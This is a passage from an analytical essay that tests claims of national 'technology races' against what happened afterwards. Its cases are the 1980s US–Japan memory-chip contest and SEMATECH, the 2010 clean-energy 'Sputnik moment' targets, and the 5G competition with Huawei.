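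Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) describes how Japanese companies used these changes of generation to enter the market. American companies invested cautiously after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese companies filled the gap, and by 1979 they had 40 per cent of the market for the newest chip. The same thing happened in the recession of 1981–82, when they took 70 per cent of the next generation. From 1978 to 1985 Japanese chipmakers put about 28 per cent of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American chipmakers. Most of them belonged to large electronics groups with close ties to a bank, so they could keep building factories while they lost money. Quality also helped them, and in 1981 Hewlett-Packard, a large American buyer, reported far fewer defects in Japanese chips than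 in American ones.

Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 per cent to 20 per cent, while Japan's rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent. At least ten American companies had once made DRAMs, but only two still sold them on the open market.

### What the warning said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which five American chipmakers had founded in 1977, blamed the Japanese government in a 1983 report. The association claimed that Japan had given its chip industry between $507 million and $2 billion from 1976 to 1982, and asked Washington to get American companies into the Japanese market. Irwin thinks the Japanese government's role was modest, and puts its main research programme at $200 million over four years.

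The broadest warning came from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, in *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (February 1987). Its task force, led by Norman Augustine, an executive at the defence contractor Martin Marietta, reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to offset larger Soviet numbers, and that this technology relied on electronics, which in turn relied on semiconductors. It argued that a country could lead in semiconductors only if its companies made chips in high volume, and that DRAM set the pace. If memory production went abroad, the task force expected microprocessors, the makers of chip-making equipment, and then computers and telecommunications to follow. It warned that American companies might "very soon" be competitive only in small, specialised parts of the market.

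The task force had good data on what had already happened. The American share of chips sold on the open market had fallen from nearly 60 per cent in 1975 to an estimated 45 per cent or less in 1986. The American share of the most advanced DRAMs had fallen from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. This drop is steeper than Irwin's because it excludes older generations. By then, those who had doubted the Japanese threat had a poor record. When chip executives warned Robert Strauss, President Jimmy Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly replied, "So?" In 1979 the US International Trade Commission had concluded that the American industry could keep its lead.

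The people who raised this alarm stood to gain from it as much as the Air Force had from the missile gap. Companies that sold memory wanted less competition and higher prices, while IBM, which both made and bought chips, held the association back from filing complaints about Japanese prices. Still, the memory makers were right that they were losing to Japanese competitors.

### What came true

The task force was right about memory chips, a market American companies had mostly lost by the time it reported, but it wrongly expected the rest of the industry to follow. American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s and now account for about half of those sales.

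At least one analyst saw this possibility at the time. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that the United States had lost its lead mainly in memory and some manufacturing technology. He judged that its advantage in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, was secure. Tens of millions of machines ran software written for American microprocessors, so a Japanese competitor would have to run the same software or leap far ahead. He also calculated that most of the recent fall in American chip output had nothing to do with Japan. Between 1984 and 1985, world production fell by 13.2 per cent and American production by 19.4 per cent. If the American share had held steady, American production would still have fallen as much as world production, which was about two-thirds of the actual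 drop.

The chip industry then made money in ways the task force had not expected. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM in 1970, left the business in 1985 and grew rich on microprocessors for personal computers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, made only chips designed by other companies. This let American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips without owning factories, although the task force had assumed that leadership in technology depended on leadership in manufacturing.

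Japan also lost its lead in memory chips, to South Korea, which Webre had named as a coming competitor. According to the encyclopedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 75 per cent in 1987 to 20 per cent in 2001, while Korea's rose from 5 to 40 per cent and overtook Japan's in 1998. The article attributes this to American trade measures against Japan, but Korean companies such as Samsung also kept investing through slumps, as Japanese companies had done when competing with the Americans.

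The Pentagon did come to depend on foreign factories, but more slowly than the task force expected and mainly in a different country. The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), and its chairman, Eric Evans, has since written that the department ["urgently needs"](Defense Science Board) a strategy for microelectronics.

In 2022 Congress set aside about $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. The most advanced chips, including the AI chips whose export the US government now restricts, still come mostly from Taiwan.

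### The trade agreement and SEMATECH

Washington first responded by signing a trade agreement with Japan in 1986. Japan promised to stop its companies from "dumping" chips, or selling them abroad below cost. It also agreed to help foreign companies raise their share of the Japanese chip market from 10 to 20 per cent within five years. The US Commerce Department calculated minimum prices, and Webre reports that the first calculations made American DRAM prices quadruple overnight. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because he judged that Japan had broken the agreement.

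The minimum prices did not allow for chipmakers' costs falling with practice. Suppose a company's first million chips cost $10 each and its second million $2, because practice reduces waste. If it sells them all at $7, it loses $3 on each early chip but makes $2 million overall. A price floor of $10 would rule this out. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor guaranteed high profits to memory producers, and Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of the memory. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their American competitors.

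American computer makers got the price floor removed in 1991. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing that year, Senator Max Baucus defended the agreement, saying it had stopped dumping, although foreign companies were still far short of 20 per cent of the Japanese market. Their share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992. The market-share target therefore has a better claim to success than the price floor.

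The second response was SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed with the government in 1987 to improve manufacturing. Webre describes a plan to spend $1.5 billion over six years, with Washington paying about $600 million. In practice the budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the Pentagon paid just under half. According to the National Academies, federal spending eventually totaled about $850 million.

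Admirers credit SEMATECH with part of the American recovery. Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested the case for subsidizing it in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*. Members' total research spending should have risen if the consortium led them to do useful research they would otherwise have skipped, and fallen if it only let them share work that each would have done anyway. Irwin and Klenow found that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which fits sharing. Sharing can save companies money, so they have reason to pay for it without a subsidy. However, *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the studies, describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant.

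The best case for SEMATECH concerns American makers of chip-making equipment. Their share of the world market fell from over 90 per cent in the early 1970s to under half by 1986. SEMATECH put much of its effort into helping them, and they recovered in the 1990s, though nobody knows how they would have done without it. Most of the American chip industry's recovery came from microprocessors and chip design, where American companies had never lost their lead and SEMATECH had much less involvement.

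Japan was a real rival and had already reached the goal of making better and cheaper memory. But DRAM share was a poor measure of the race because it tracked the memory business, not the whole chip industry. The prize was also smaller than the task force thought. DRAMs made up only 7 per cent of the American chip market in 1985, so the alarm depended on other products following them abroad. Being first also gave no lasting advantage in a product that any competent factory could copy. American companies lost the DRAM market to Japan, which then lost it to Korea. Being first did give a lasting advantage in microprocessors, because customers had already bought software that ran on them.

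### The second Sputnik moment

On 29 November 2010, Steven Chu, President Barack Obama's energy secretary and a Nobel laureate in physics, spoke to the National Press Club in Washington. His slides, *Is the Energy Race our new "Sputnik" Moment?* (Chu, 2010), quoted Norman Augustine on the folly of cutting research in hard times. Chu warned that America's leadership in innovation was at risk and that "time is running out". His department's press release referred to a ["global race for the jobs of the future"](#).

 

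Obama took up the comparison in his State of the Union address in January 2011, saying, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment." The two men set several targets. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) printed Obama's goals for electric cars and clean electricity, and *Obama's initiatives to spur electric vehicles and solar electricity* (Kramer, 2011) reported the goal for solar power.

| Target | Deadline | Outcome |
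|---|---|---|
| The United States to be the first country with a million electric vehicles | 2015 | China got there first, in 2017; the United States followed in 2018 |
| Large solar plants to cost 75 per cent less, about $1 per watt | 2020 | The Energy Department announced in 2017 that large plants had met its goal for the price of their electricity |
| A car battery with a 500-mile range, three to five times cheaper than lithium-ion | None | Lithium-ion cars reached that range in 2021, at luxury prices |
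| 80 per cent of electricity from clean sources | 2035 | Not yet due |

China now makes most of the equipment that Chu and Obama were talking about. The solar figures below come from *Recent trends*, the battery figures from *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026), and the car figures from *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), all published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The wind figures come from the renewable energy network REN21 (2026).

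| Product | China's share of the world total | Other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 2024 | About 80% | India, 4% |
| Polysilicon and wafers for solar panels, 2024 | About 90% | All others, about 10% |
| Battery cells, 2025 | Over 80% | European Union and United States, small and similar shares |
| Electric cars, 2025 | Nearly 75% (16 million cars) | European Union, about 15% |
| Wind equipment, 2024 | 64–75% | All others, 25–36% |

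### Invention or scale

Chu and Obama chose the right industries. The IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding* puts the world market for clean energy technologies at nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025. But Chu and Obama mostly measured the race by invention. Chu's slides compared countries by patents, research papers, doctorates and supercomputer speed. The United States still led in research papers, but it was already well behind in solar manufacturing, since China made 40 per cent of the world's solar equipment, according to the APS's *U.S. New 'Sputnik Moment'* (2010).

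Chu knew about the manufacturing gap. In one slide he said that the United States was losing its high-tech manufacturing base. In another he described Suntech, a Chinese company, then the world's third-largest maker of solar cells, that concentrated on cutting its manufacturing costs. His main remedy was nevertheless more federal money for research, which his department would have spent. The Suntech example pointed to a different conclusion. The company's founder had earned his doctorate in Australia and it bought its raw silicon from American suppliers, so its advantage lay in manufacturing.

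Batteries followed the same pattern. Researchers at the University of Texas identified lithium iron phosphate as a battery material in the 1990s. It is now used in over half of electric-car batteries and over 90 per cent of grid-storage batteries, and China makes almost all of them. Chu had hoped for a metal-air battery, which weighs less because it draws oxygen from the air. The IEA's *How can innovation help secure future battery markets and mineral supplies?* reports that metal-air developers now aim at long-duration storage instead of cars, because lithium-ion kept improving. Improvements in the established technology had also undercut ICOT's special processors.

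Scale matters so much because battery makers learn by producing. A new factory throws away many of its cells, while Chinese factories on average sell well over 90 per cent of theirs. If two factories spend the same on each cell they make, but one can sell 90 per cent of its output and the other 70 per cent, each sellable cell costs the second factory 29 per cent more. The IEA estimates that production costs in Europe and the United States are up to 50 per cent higher than in China, before subsidies.

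The solar target shows that a country can reach its goal without winning the race. Solar power in the United States became as cheap as Chu had wanted, largely because factories in Asia made panels so cheaply. The price of solar power was therefore a good measure of progress towards cheap energy, but it was a poor guide to who would make the equipment.

### What the winner got

China's manufacturing lead has brought it exports, jobs and influence over other countries' supplies. It exported more than $165 billion of clean energy technology in 2025, half of the world total excluding trade within the European Union. REN21 estimates that clean energy industries, including investment in them, accounted for about 9.3 per cent of China's economy that year. China has restricted exports of some battery components since 2023. The IEA estimates that if China stopped all battery exports, electric-car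 factories elsewhere would lose $17 billion of output a month.

Profits have been much harder to achieve. According to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*, global manufacturing capacity in 2024 was more than twice demand for solar panels and more than three times demand for battery cells. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion that year. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary had gone bankrupt in 2013, less than three years after Chu held the company up as an example.

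Much of the benefit went to buyers. According to pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), the world installed 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, including 368 in China, 68.7 in the European Union, 48.3 in India and 43.1 in the United States. Countries that make few panels still got cheap electricity, so manufacturing share mattered for exports and security of supply but much less for the cost of energy.

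This race also had a real rival, and its goals proved reachable, some with ordinary lithium-ion batteries. The prize was large, though less profitable than the talk of winning suggested. The claim failed mainly on how it measured the race and on the value of being first. American scientists invented the modern solar cell in 1954 and a Japanese company sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but China came later and built more factories. Chu did not fully believe that the winner would take everything. He told his audience that the United States had much to gain from cooperating with China and India, which also offered new markets.

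### Did government support decide it?

The case that government policy made a difference starts with China, where the IEA lists consistent policy and financial support among the reasons for low costs. The United States also raised tariffs and paid tax credits for domestic production between 2023 and 2025, and over that period the share of its demand met by American factories rose by 40 percentage points for solar panels and 25 points for battery cells. The European Union set targets for domestic manufacturing without systematic funding, and the IEA expects it to miss them.

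Sceptics can reply that the IEA also credits China's low costs to skilled workers, cheap energy and suppliers close to one another. Early Chinese solar companies grew by selling to Germany, whose government paid households to install panels, so the subsidy that helped them most may have been German. American support in Chu's time had mixed results. The government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made unusual cylindrical solar panels. The company went bankrupt in 2011 when ordinary panels became cheap. The government also lent $465 million to Tesla, which used ordinary lithium-ion cells and repaid the loan early. The new American factories are also costly. Tax credits and changes in trade offset only about half of the rise in average costs, and most of the gains came in the last steps of production. China still has 95 per cent of the world's capacity to make solar wafers,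 according to pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

Government support probably strongly influenced where companies built factories, especially when it lasted long enough for them to learn. Governments were much less reliable at picking the winning invention.

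## The race to 5G, 2017 to today

While China was coming to dominate solar panels and batteries, one of its companies, Huawei, became the world's largest maker of equipment for mobile phone networks. As American officials and phone companies prepared for 5G, the fifth generation of those networks, they described it as a race that China might win. In October 2018 the White House published an article titled "America Will Win the Global Race to 5G". The phone companies promised millions of jobs if governments helped them move fast. They built the networks roughly on time, but most of the promised benefits have yet to appear.

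### Why range matters

A mobile phone exchanges radio signals with a base station, a set of antennas on a tower, roof or pole. The base station passes the data to the operator's core network, the central computers that route calls and internet traffic. 5G promised faster downloads than 4G and lower latency. Latency is the delay before data arrives, and it matters for steering a machine remotely. 5G also lets a base station serve more devices at once.

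Most of the extra speed comes from spectrum, the radio frequencies that governments let operators use. A wider band of frequencies carries more data per second. Medin and Louie (2019) explain in *The 5G Ecosystem*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, that a 4G phone could combine up to five channels of 20 megahertz (MHz) each, and a 5G phone five channels of 100 MHz. They expected 5G to be about twenty times as fast as 4G. The frequencies that operators already used had little room for such wide channels, so governments had to find more spectrum.

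Higher frequencies have more bandwidth available but a shorter range. *Accelerating the 5G Economy in the US*, an article that the Boston Consulting Group produced with the wireless industry, gives rough distances. Low-band signals travel many miles and pass through buildings, but are slow. Mid-band signals, such as those at 3 or 4 gigahertz (GHz), reach up to about half a mile. High-band or millimetre-wave signals, mostly above 24 GHz, are the fastest but reach only about one city block, and a wall, a tree or a person's body can stop them.

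The number of base stations a network needs depends on their range, because the area a station covers grows with the square of its range. If a millimetre-wave station reaches a tenth of a mile and a mid-band station half a mile, the mid-band station covers 25 times the area, so an operator using millimetre-wave would need about 25 times as many stations. Google estimated the difference for the Defense Innovation Board by modelling 5G equipment on 72,735 existing American towers and rooftops. Mid-band equipment on those sites would give 57.4 per cent of Americans at least 100 megabits per second, compared with 11.6 per cent for millimetre-wave equipment. To reach 72 per cent with millimetre-wave, operators would need about 13 million stations on utility poles, costing $400 billion.

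American operators were concentrating on millimetre-wave spectrum. The federal government, and the armed forces in particular, held most of the mid-band spectrum that other countries were using for 5G.

### Two forecasts, a ranking and one sponsor

CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, paid for the best-known forecasts. The consulting firm Accenture (2017) estimated that operators would invest up to $275 billion over seven years, and that 5G could create up to 3 million jobs and add about $500 billion to GDP. Building the networks would account for about 850,000 of the jobs, and wider effects on local economies for the other 2.2 million. Accenture assumed that people would adopt 5G much as they had adopted earlier generations.

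CTIA's *The Global Race to 5G* (2018) included a ranking by the consultancy Analysys Mason, which compared ten countries on spectrum, rules for building stations, industry investment and government support. China came narrowly first, followed by South Korea, the United States and Japan. The ranking measured how prepared each country was, and a government could climb it by auctioning more spectrum and making it quicker and cheaper to put up base stations, both of which CTIA wanted.

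In February 2021 BCG made a larger forecast than Accenture's, predicting that 5G would add $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion to the American economy and create 3.8 million to 4.6 million jobs by 2030. In announcing the forecast, BCG warned that each six-month delay in building the networks could cost $25 billion of those benefits. At that rate, a two-year delay would cost $100 billion, or 6 to 7 per cent of the total, so the sponsor's own figures gave little reason to treat 5G as a race.

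Other forecasts were higher. *Will 5G be boon to employment that proponents claim?* (Kampis, 2020) reports that a study for the Free State Foundation, a think tank in Maryland, forecast 8.5 million jobs between 2019 and 2025. American payrolls grew by roughly 8 million jobs in that time, so 5G would have had to account for all of the growth.

### The argument from 4G

Milo Medin and Gilman Louie made the most detailed case for hurrying. Medin was a Google executive, and Louie was a venture capitalist who had run In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that the CIA set up. Their report is dated 3 April 2019, the day South Korea's operators rushed out the first 5G phone service, hours ahead of Verizon's launch in parts of Chicago and Minneapolis.

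Medin and Louie based their argument on the history of 4G. In the early 2010s AT&T and Verizon quickly built 4G networks that were about ten times as fast as 3G. People bought better phones to use them, and American companies such as Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix developed services for those phones. As other countries built 4G, the phones and services spread with it. The leader could also set the specifications that everyone else had to build to. "The country that owns 5G will own many of these innovations," they wrote, and they thought that country would probably not be the United States.

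They wanted the Pentagon to share its mid-band spectrum with phone companies. Google was one of the companies developing software to manage such sharing, so it stood to gain from the advice, but that doesn't affect the physics of how far radio waves travel. The table compares their main predictions with what happened.

| Prediction, April 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| American operators will not be able to cover the country with millimetre-wave | Correct; they turned to mid-band |
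| Mid-band will become the world standard for wide coverage | Correct |
| China will build the first widespread 5G network | Correct, with nearly 3.75 million base stations by April 2024 |
| Chinese equipment makers will keep gaining market share | Partly correct; Huawei leads worldwide, but Ericsson leads outside China |
| Chinese phones and internet services will probably become dominant abroad | Mostly wrong so far |
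| The leader will gain hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade, and many jobs | Not due until 2029; little sign of it yet |

Medin and Louie's advice on mid-band was good. Others had seen the problem too. CTIA had expected the United States to rank only sixth of ten countries in available mid-band spectrum by the end of 2018, and the consultants Sosa and Rafert, in *Economic Impacts of Reallocating Mid-Band Spectrum to 5G*, called this spectrum "a practical necessity" for fast 5G. The government changed course. In an auction that ended in early 2021, operators bid about $81 billion for mid-band licences, and they later bought rights to frequencies shared with the military. By the end of 2022, according to BCG, 95 per cent of Americans had access to a 5G network and about 80 per cent to one capable of 200 megabits per second. Medin and Louie had based their prediction about mid-band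 on how many people a given set of towers could serve, which engineers could calculate in advance.

They were much less careful with the usual measure of the race, the number of base stations. They wrote that China had about 350,000 "5G-operable" base stations, nearly ten times as many as the United States. Most of these cannot have been working 5G stations. *Securing Our 5G Future* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei had shipped just over 150,000 worldwide by June of that year, and Chinese officials counted about 130,000 in the country at the end of it. The number of stations is also a poor guide to the quality of a network, because the number needed depends heavily on each station's range. If American operators had put up the 13 million millimetre-wave stations in Google's calculation, they would have had far more stations than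 China but still left more than a quarter of Americans without fast 5G.

Apple and Samsung each sold more phones in 2025 than any Chinese company. This was not a clean test of the prediction, because from 2019 the US government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, which badly damaged its phone business abroad. TikTok did become one of the world's most popular apps, but it spread on 4G phones, including in countries with hardly any 5G.

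Medin and Louie also expected China to shape the standards, and Huawei did take a large part in writing them at 3GPP, the international body where companies agree on 5G standards. By December 2018, according to CNAS, Huawei had made 11,423 contributions, Ericsson 10,351 and Nokia 6,878, though CNAS cautioned that the number of contributions is a poor guide to their quality. But the companies agreed on a single worldwide standard, and Ericsson and Nokia could build to it as easily as Huawei.

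### Did leading in 4G create the apps?

Medin and Louie's own figures count against their account of 4G. They note that in 2009, before AT&T and Verizon built their 4G networks, all ten of the largest internet companies by revenue were American. By 2019 four of the top ten were Chinese, although the United States had led in 4G for most of the decade and China had started late.

Chinese internet companies grew in a largely protected market, since their government blocks Google and Facebook. A defender of the argument could raise this as an objection, but it means that a large home market without foreign competitors helped these companies more than early 4G would have.

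Finland is another awkward case. It had a comprehensive 4G network before the United States did, as Medin and Louie mention in passing, yet the revenue of Nokia, its largest technology company, fell from $57.6 billion in 2009 to $26.6 billion in 2018. Nokia had lost the phone market to the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007, and to phones running Google's Android software, which went on sale in 2008. Both arrived before any operator offered 4G. CTIA quoted a European Commission spokesman who blamed Europe's slow start in 4G for the collapse of its phone makers, but the timing suggests they were losing to better products.

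The leaders of earlier generations did not keep their advantage either. According to CTIA, Europe led in 2G, Japan in 3G and the United States in 4G, and most Japanese companies left the phone business after 3G. If leading one generation gave a country a lasting first-mover advantage, the same country should usually have led the next.

Fast networks surely helped people to watch videos and order taxis on their phones. Recon Analytics, another firm that CTIA hired, estimated that 4G contributed to 70 per cent growth in the American wireless industry from 2011 to 2014. But such an estimate cannot show how much of the benefit came from having 4G first rather than from having it at all. Medin and Louie themselves write that people elsewhere got the same phones and apps once their countries had built 4G.

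### Looking for the economic effect

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, tested whether 5G had delivered on its promise in American counties. *The 5G Promise Falls Short of Reality* (Ford 2025) compares five outcomes in 2014 to 2018, before 5G, with those in 2022 and 2023, using a main sample of 2,935 counties. It measures each county's 5G coverage in December 2022 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If 5G helps, outcomes should have improved more in counties with more coverage.

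In a simple version of this comparison, full coverage appears to raise employment by about 7 per cent. But when Ford pretended that 5G had arrived in 2018 and used only the earlier years, he found a gain of about 9 per cent. 5G cannot have caused that, because hardly anyone had it yet. Operators had built first in large, growing places, which would have pulled ahead of the others anyway.

To correct for this, Ford gave more weight to counties that were similar in population and growth but had different coverage, and for every outcome except GDP he allowed each county to continue along its own earlier trend. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95 per cent range, calculated from his published test statistics.

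| Outcome | Estimated effect of full coverage | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.3% | −2% to +3% |
| Total wages | −0.2% | −3% to +3% |
| Business establishments | +0.5% | −1% to +2% |
| Personal income | −0.9% | −3% to +2% |
| GDP | +0.6% | −6% to +7% |

None of these estimates is statistically different from zero. Ford also sorted the counties into ten groups by coverage and compared the least-covered group with each of the other nine on all five outcomes. None of those 45 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect.

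Ford fairly described his results as showing no measurable economic impact so far, but they do not prove that the impact was zero. BCG's forecast of roughly $1.5 trillion over a decade is about $150 billion a year, or half a per cent of American GDP. Ford's range of −6 to +7 per cent is too wide to detect a gain that small. The jobs forecast is easier to test, since 4.5 million jobs would be about 3 per cent of American employment, at the top of his range for employment. But BCG's forecast runs to 2030, and Ford's data stop in 2023.

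Ford acknowledged that operators had not chosen counties at random, and that the pandemic fell between his two periods and may have hurt some counties more than others, but he did not correct for the pandemic. He measured where 5G was available, not how many people used it, and a comparison between counties misses any benefit that spread evenly across the country. His text and table are inconsistent about whether GDP passed his checks for earlier trends. The timing also matters, because the paper appeared in May 2025, days after the House had passed a budget bill that counted on $88 billion from spectrum auctions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Phoenix Center Bombshell* points out, and Ford was urging Congress to be sceptical of the industry's case for more spectrum.

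Researchers who do find economic gains have mostly studied earlier networks or internet speed in general. Eisenach and Kulick's *Economic impacts of mobile broadband innovation* examined how employment and output grew as Americans adopted 4G between 2010 and 2014. It projected that if people adopted 5G in the same way, 5G would contribute about 3 million jobs and $635 billion of GDP in its fifth year, which was 2023 or 2024. *Sovereignty, Resilience and Trust* (2020), by the worldwide operators' association GSMA, also extends the gains from earlier upgrades to 5G. *Fast and furious* (2025) matched records of individual firms with the internet speeds that users actually experienced, and found that higher speeds raised productivity and unstable speeds lowered it.

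The findings are compatible because faster internet probably helps businesses, but the step from 4G to 5G was small for most users. Ford cites measurements by the testing company Ookla showing that web pages loaded about 26 per cent better on 5G, whereas 4G had been about ten times as fast as 3G. The forecasters assumed that each new generation would matter as much as the last.

### What people did with 5G

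The biggest new use of 5G in the United States has been home internet. An operator sends the signal from a base station to a box in the house, so it doesn't have to lay a cable. BCG counted 3 million American subscribers in the third quarter of 2022, about a quarter of them in rural areas, and expected T-Mobile and Verizon to have 11 million to 13 million by 2025. The two companies had about 13 million by late 2025. Medin and Louie had suggested earlier that 5G might replace the fibre-optic lines that many households relied on. The benefit to subscribers did not depend on the United States leading China in 5G.

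Most operators began by connecting 5G antennas to their existing 4G core, which engineers call "non-standalone" 5G. This was cheap and made downloads faster, but the more ambitious uses needed a "standalone" network, which also has a 5G core. Only a standalone network can deliver the shortest delays or reserve part of the network for a particular customer, such as a factory or a hospital. By November 2025 only 72 standalone core networks were in operation, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2025), which draws on the market research firm Dell'Oro Group. Ford quotes the consulting firm Deloitte, which blamed the slow progress partly on "underwhelming returns" from operators' existing 5G investments.

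Operators outside China have since become more willing to spend. In Signal Integrity Journal's *Outside China, 5G Drives Core Network Revenue Even Higher*, Dell'Oro describes 2025 as a turning point for standalone 5G networks. Chinese operators had already built theirs and are now cutting spending.

Driverless cars were among the most common promises made for 5G, and they have arrived without much help from it. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and computers in the car do the driving, because a car that stopped working whenever it lost its signal would be dangerous.

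China has gone furthest in putting 5G into factories, mines and hospitals. Zhao Zhiguo, chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, claimed that 5G had directly generated 5.6 trillion yuan ($787.5 billion) of output in its first five years and a further 14 trillion yuan indirectly, according to RCR Wireless. Zhao's ministry licensed the networks, so it had reason to present them as a success. A more serious problem is that such a total can include activity that would have gone ahead on 4G. A comparison of Chinese provinces or cities along the lines of Ford's study would be a much better measure of what 5G added.

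The business case was already in doubt when the race began. In 2019 CNAS wrote that nobody yet knew how Chinese operators would make 5G profitable, although an official estimate put their spending for the decade at up to $411 billion. CNAS called the idea of a race for 5G "problematic" and advised the government to put security ahead of speed, but it still expected 5G to add trillions to the world economy.

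### Huawei's sales and the bans

American officials wanted to keep Huawei out of other countries' networks as well as their own. They feared that the Chinese government could make the company spy on its customers or disrupt their networks. Medin and Louie explained that an equipment supplier has so much access because its staff often install and maintain the network and can load new software onto it at any time. An operator that loses trust in its supplier may have to rebuild almost the whole network.

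Allies were slow to agree. Huawei's equipment was good and cheap, and by 2019 the company had 50 commercial 5G contracts in at least 30 countries. Medin and Louie expected Germany and Britain to keep using it. But in July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Huawei nevertheless remains the largest supplier of radio access equipment (a network's base stations and antennas), according to 2025 rankings by the research firm Omdia, reported in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*.

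| Market | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |
| World outside China | Ericsson | Huawei | Nokia |
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

Medin and Louie feared that the Western suppliers would shrink until they could no longer pay for research. Ericsson and Nokia have survived, and the industry has become even more concentrated. Five companies had 96 per cent of sales in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group*. Its earlier article, *Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share*, describes the top two pulling away from the rest.

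The market they share is small. Omdia puts it at $35 billion a year worldwide, less than a tenth of Apple's revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that the market shrank by about a fifth between 2022 and 2024. The larger gains were always supposed to come from what other industries would do with the networks.

Some governments now want Huawei out of their networks, but removing its equipment may cost more than the industry's sales for a year. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed that operators replace equipment from high-risk suppliers within 36 months. The member states have asked for a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' association, estimates the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang 2026, *EU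 push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*).

Operators would pay much of that bill, so their estimate is probably high. *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (Euronews, 2026) describes their campaign against the plan. *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports similar complaints. Drei Austria said a large-scale replacement would take years and cost it several hundred million euros. Even by the Commission's lower estimate, choosing a supplier that a government later rejects has been expensive, regardless of who launched 5G first.

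### Did America lose?

*America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, January 2026), by three former US government and intelligence-community staff, argues that Washington trusted in better technology while Chinese companies sold equipment that was "good enough, cheap enough". American warnings about security won sympathy in poorer countries but could not make up for the difference in price. Bans on Chinese equipment came after operators had installed it, and American diplomats seemed to be asking countries to choose sides. Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East bought from Chinese companies. The paper uses this history to argue for American investment in open-weight AI models.

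Omdia ranks Huawei first in the three regional markets outside North America and Europe, which supports their main factual claim. Their account of the loss is also more convincing than the warnings of 2019, because it rests on price, which buyers could see, and on contracts, which anyone can count. A country that depends on a Chinese supplier for its network may hesitate to offend China, and that hesitation harms the United States even if it does not show up in GDP.

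But their account contradicts the race claim, even though it uses the same language. They describe Huawei and ZTE as fast followers that won on price. If that is right, being first was not what mattered. The United States also didn't have much of an industry to lose. As CNAS noted in 2019, few American companies were major makers of the equipment, and the suppliers that Huawei undercut were mainly Swedish and Finnish. American companies such as Qualcomm were strong in chips and patents.

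Krejsa and colleagues say that Beijing gained "vast influence" over the world's telecommunications, but they do not measure that influence. A fair test would be whether countries with Huawei networks have given way to China on matters they would otherwise have resisted. Any effect of the networks would be hard to separate from the effects of Chinese trade and loans, which often go to the same countries.

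### The race to 6G

Companies expect to launch 6G around 2030, and officials already describe it in similar terms. In July 2026 the US government launched a multinational initiative to coordinate its development. *US rallies global partners on 6G as competition with China intensifies* (Chen, 2026) presents the initiative as a new phase in a global race. By the end of August the Commerce Department had brought in 24 countries (Lee, 2026, *US rallies 24 nations to compete for 6G*). In October two senators warned that China could gain an advantage in writing the rules for 6G unless the administration quickly appointed someone to lead the American delegation to the 2027 international radio conference in Shanghai (IANS, 2026, *US senators warn of China threat to 6G*).

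Some of this reflects lessons from 5G. Paul Dabbar, a Commerce Department official, has urged allies to coordinate on 6G equipment. His reasoning is that with shared standards, American and allied suppliers could sell in larger volumes and compete abroad (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*). Larger volumes would help them lower prices, and low prices won Huawei many of its customers.

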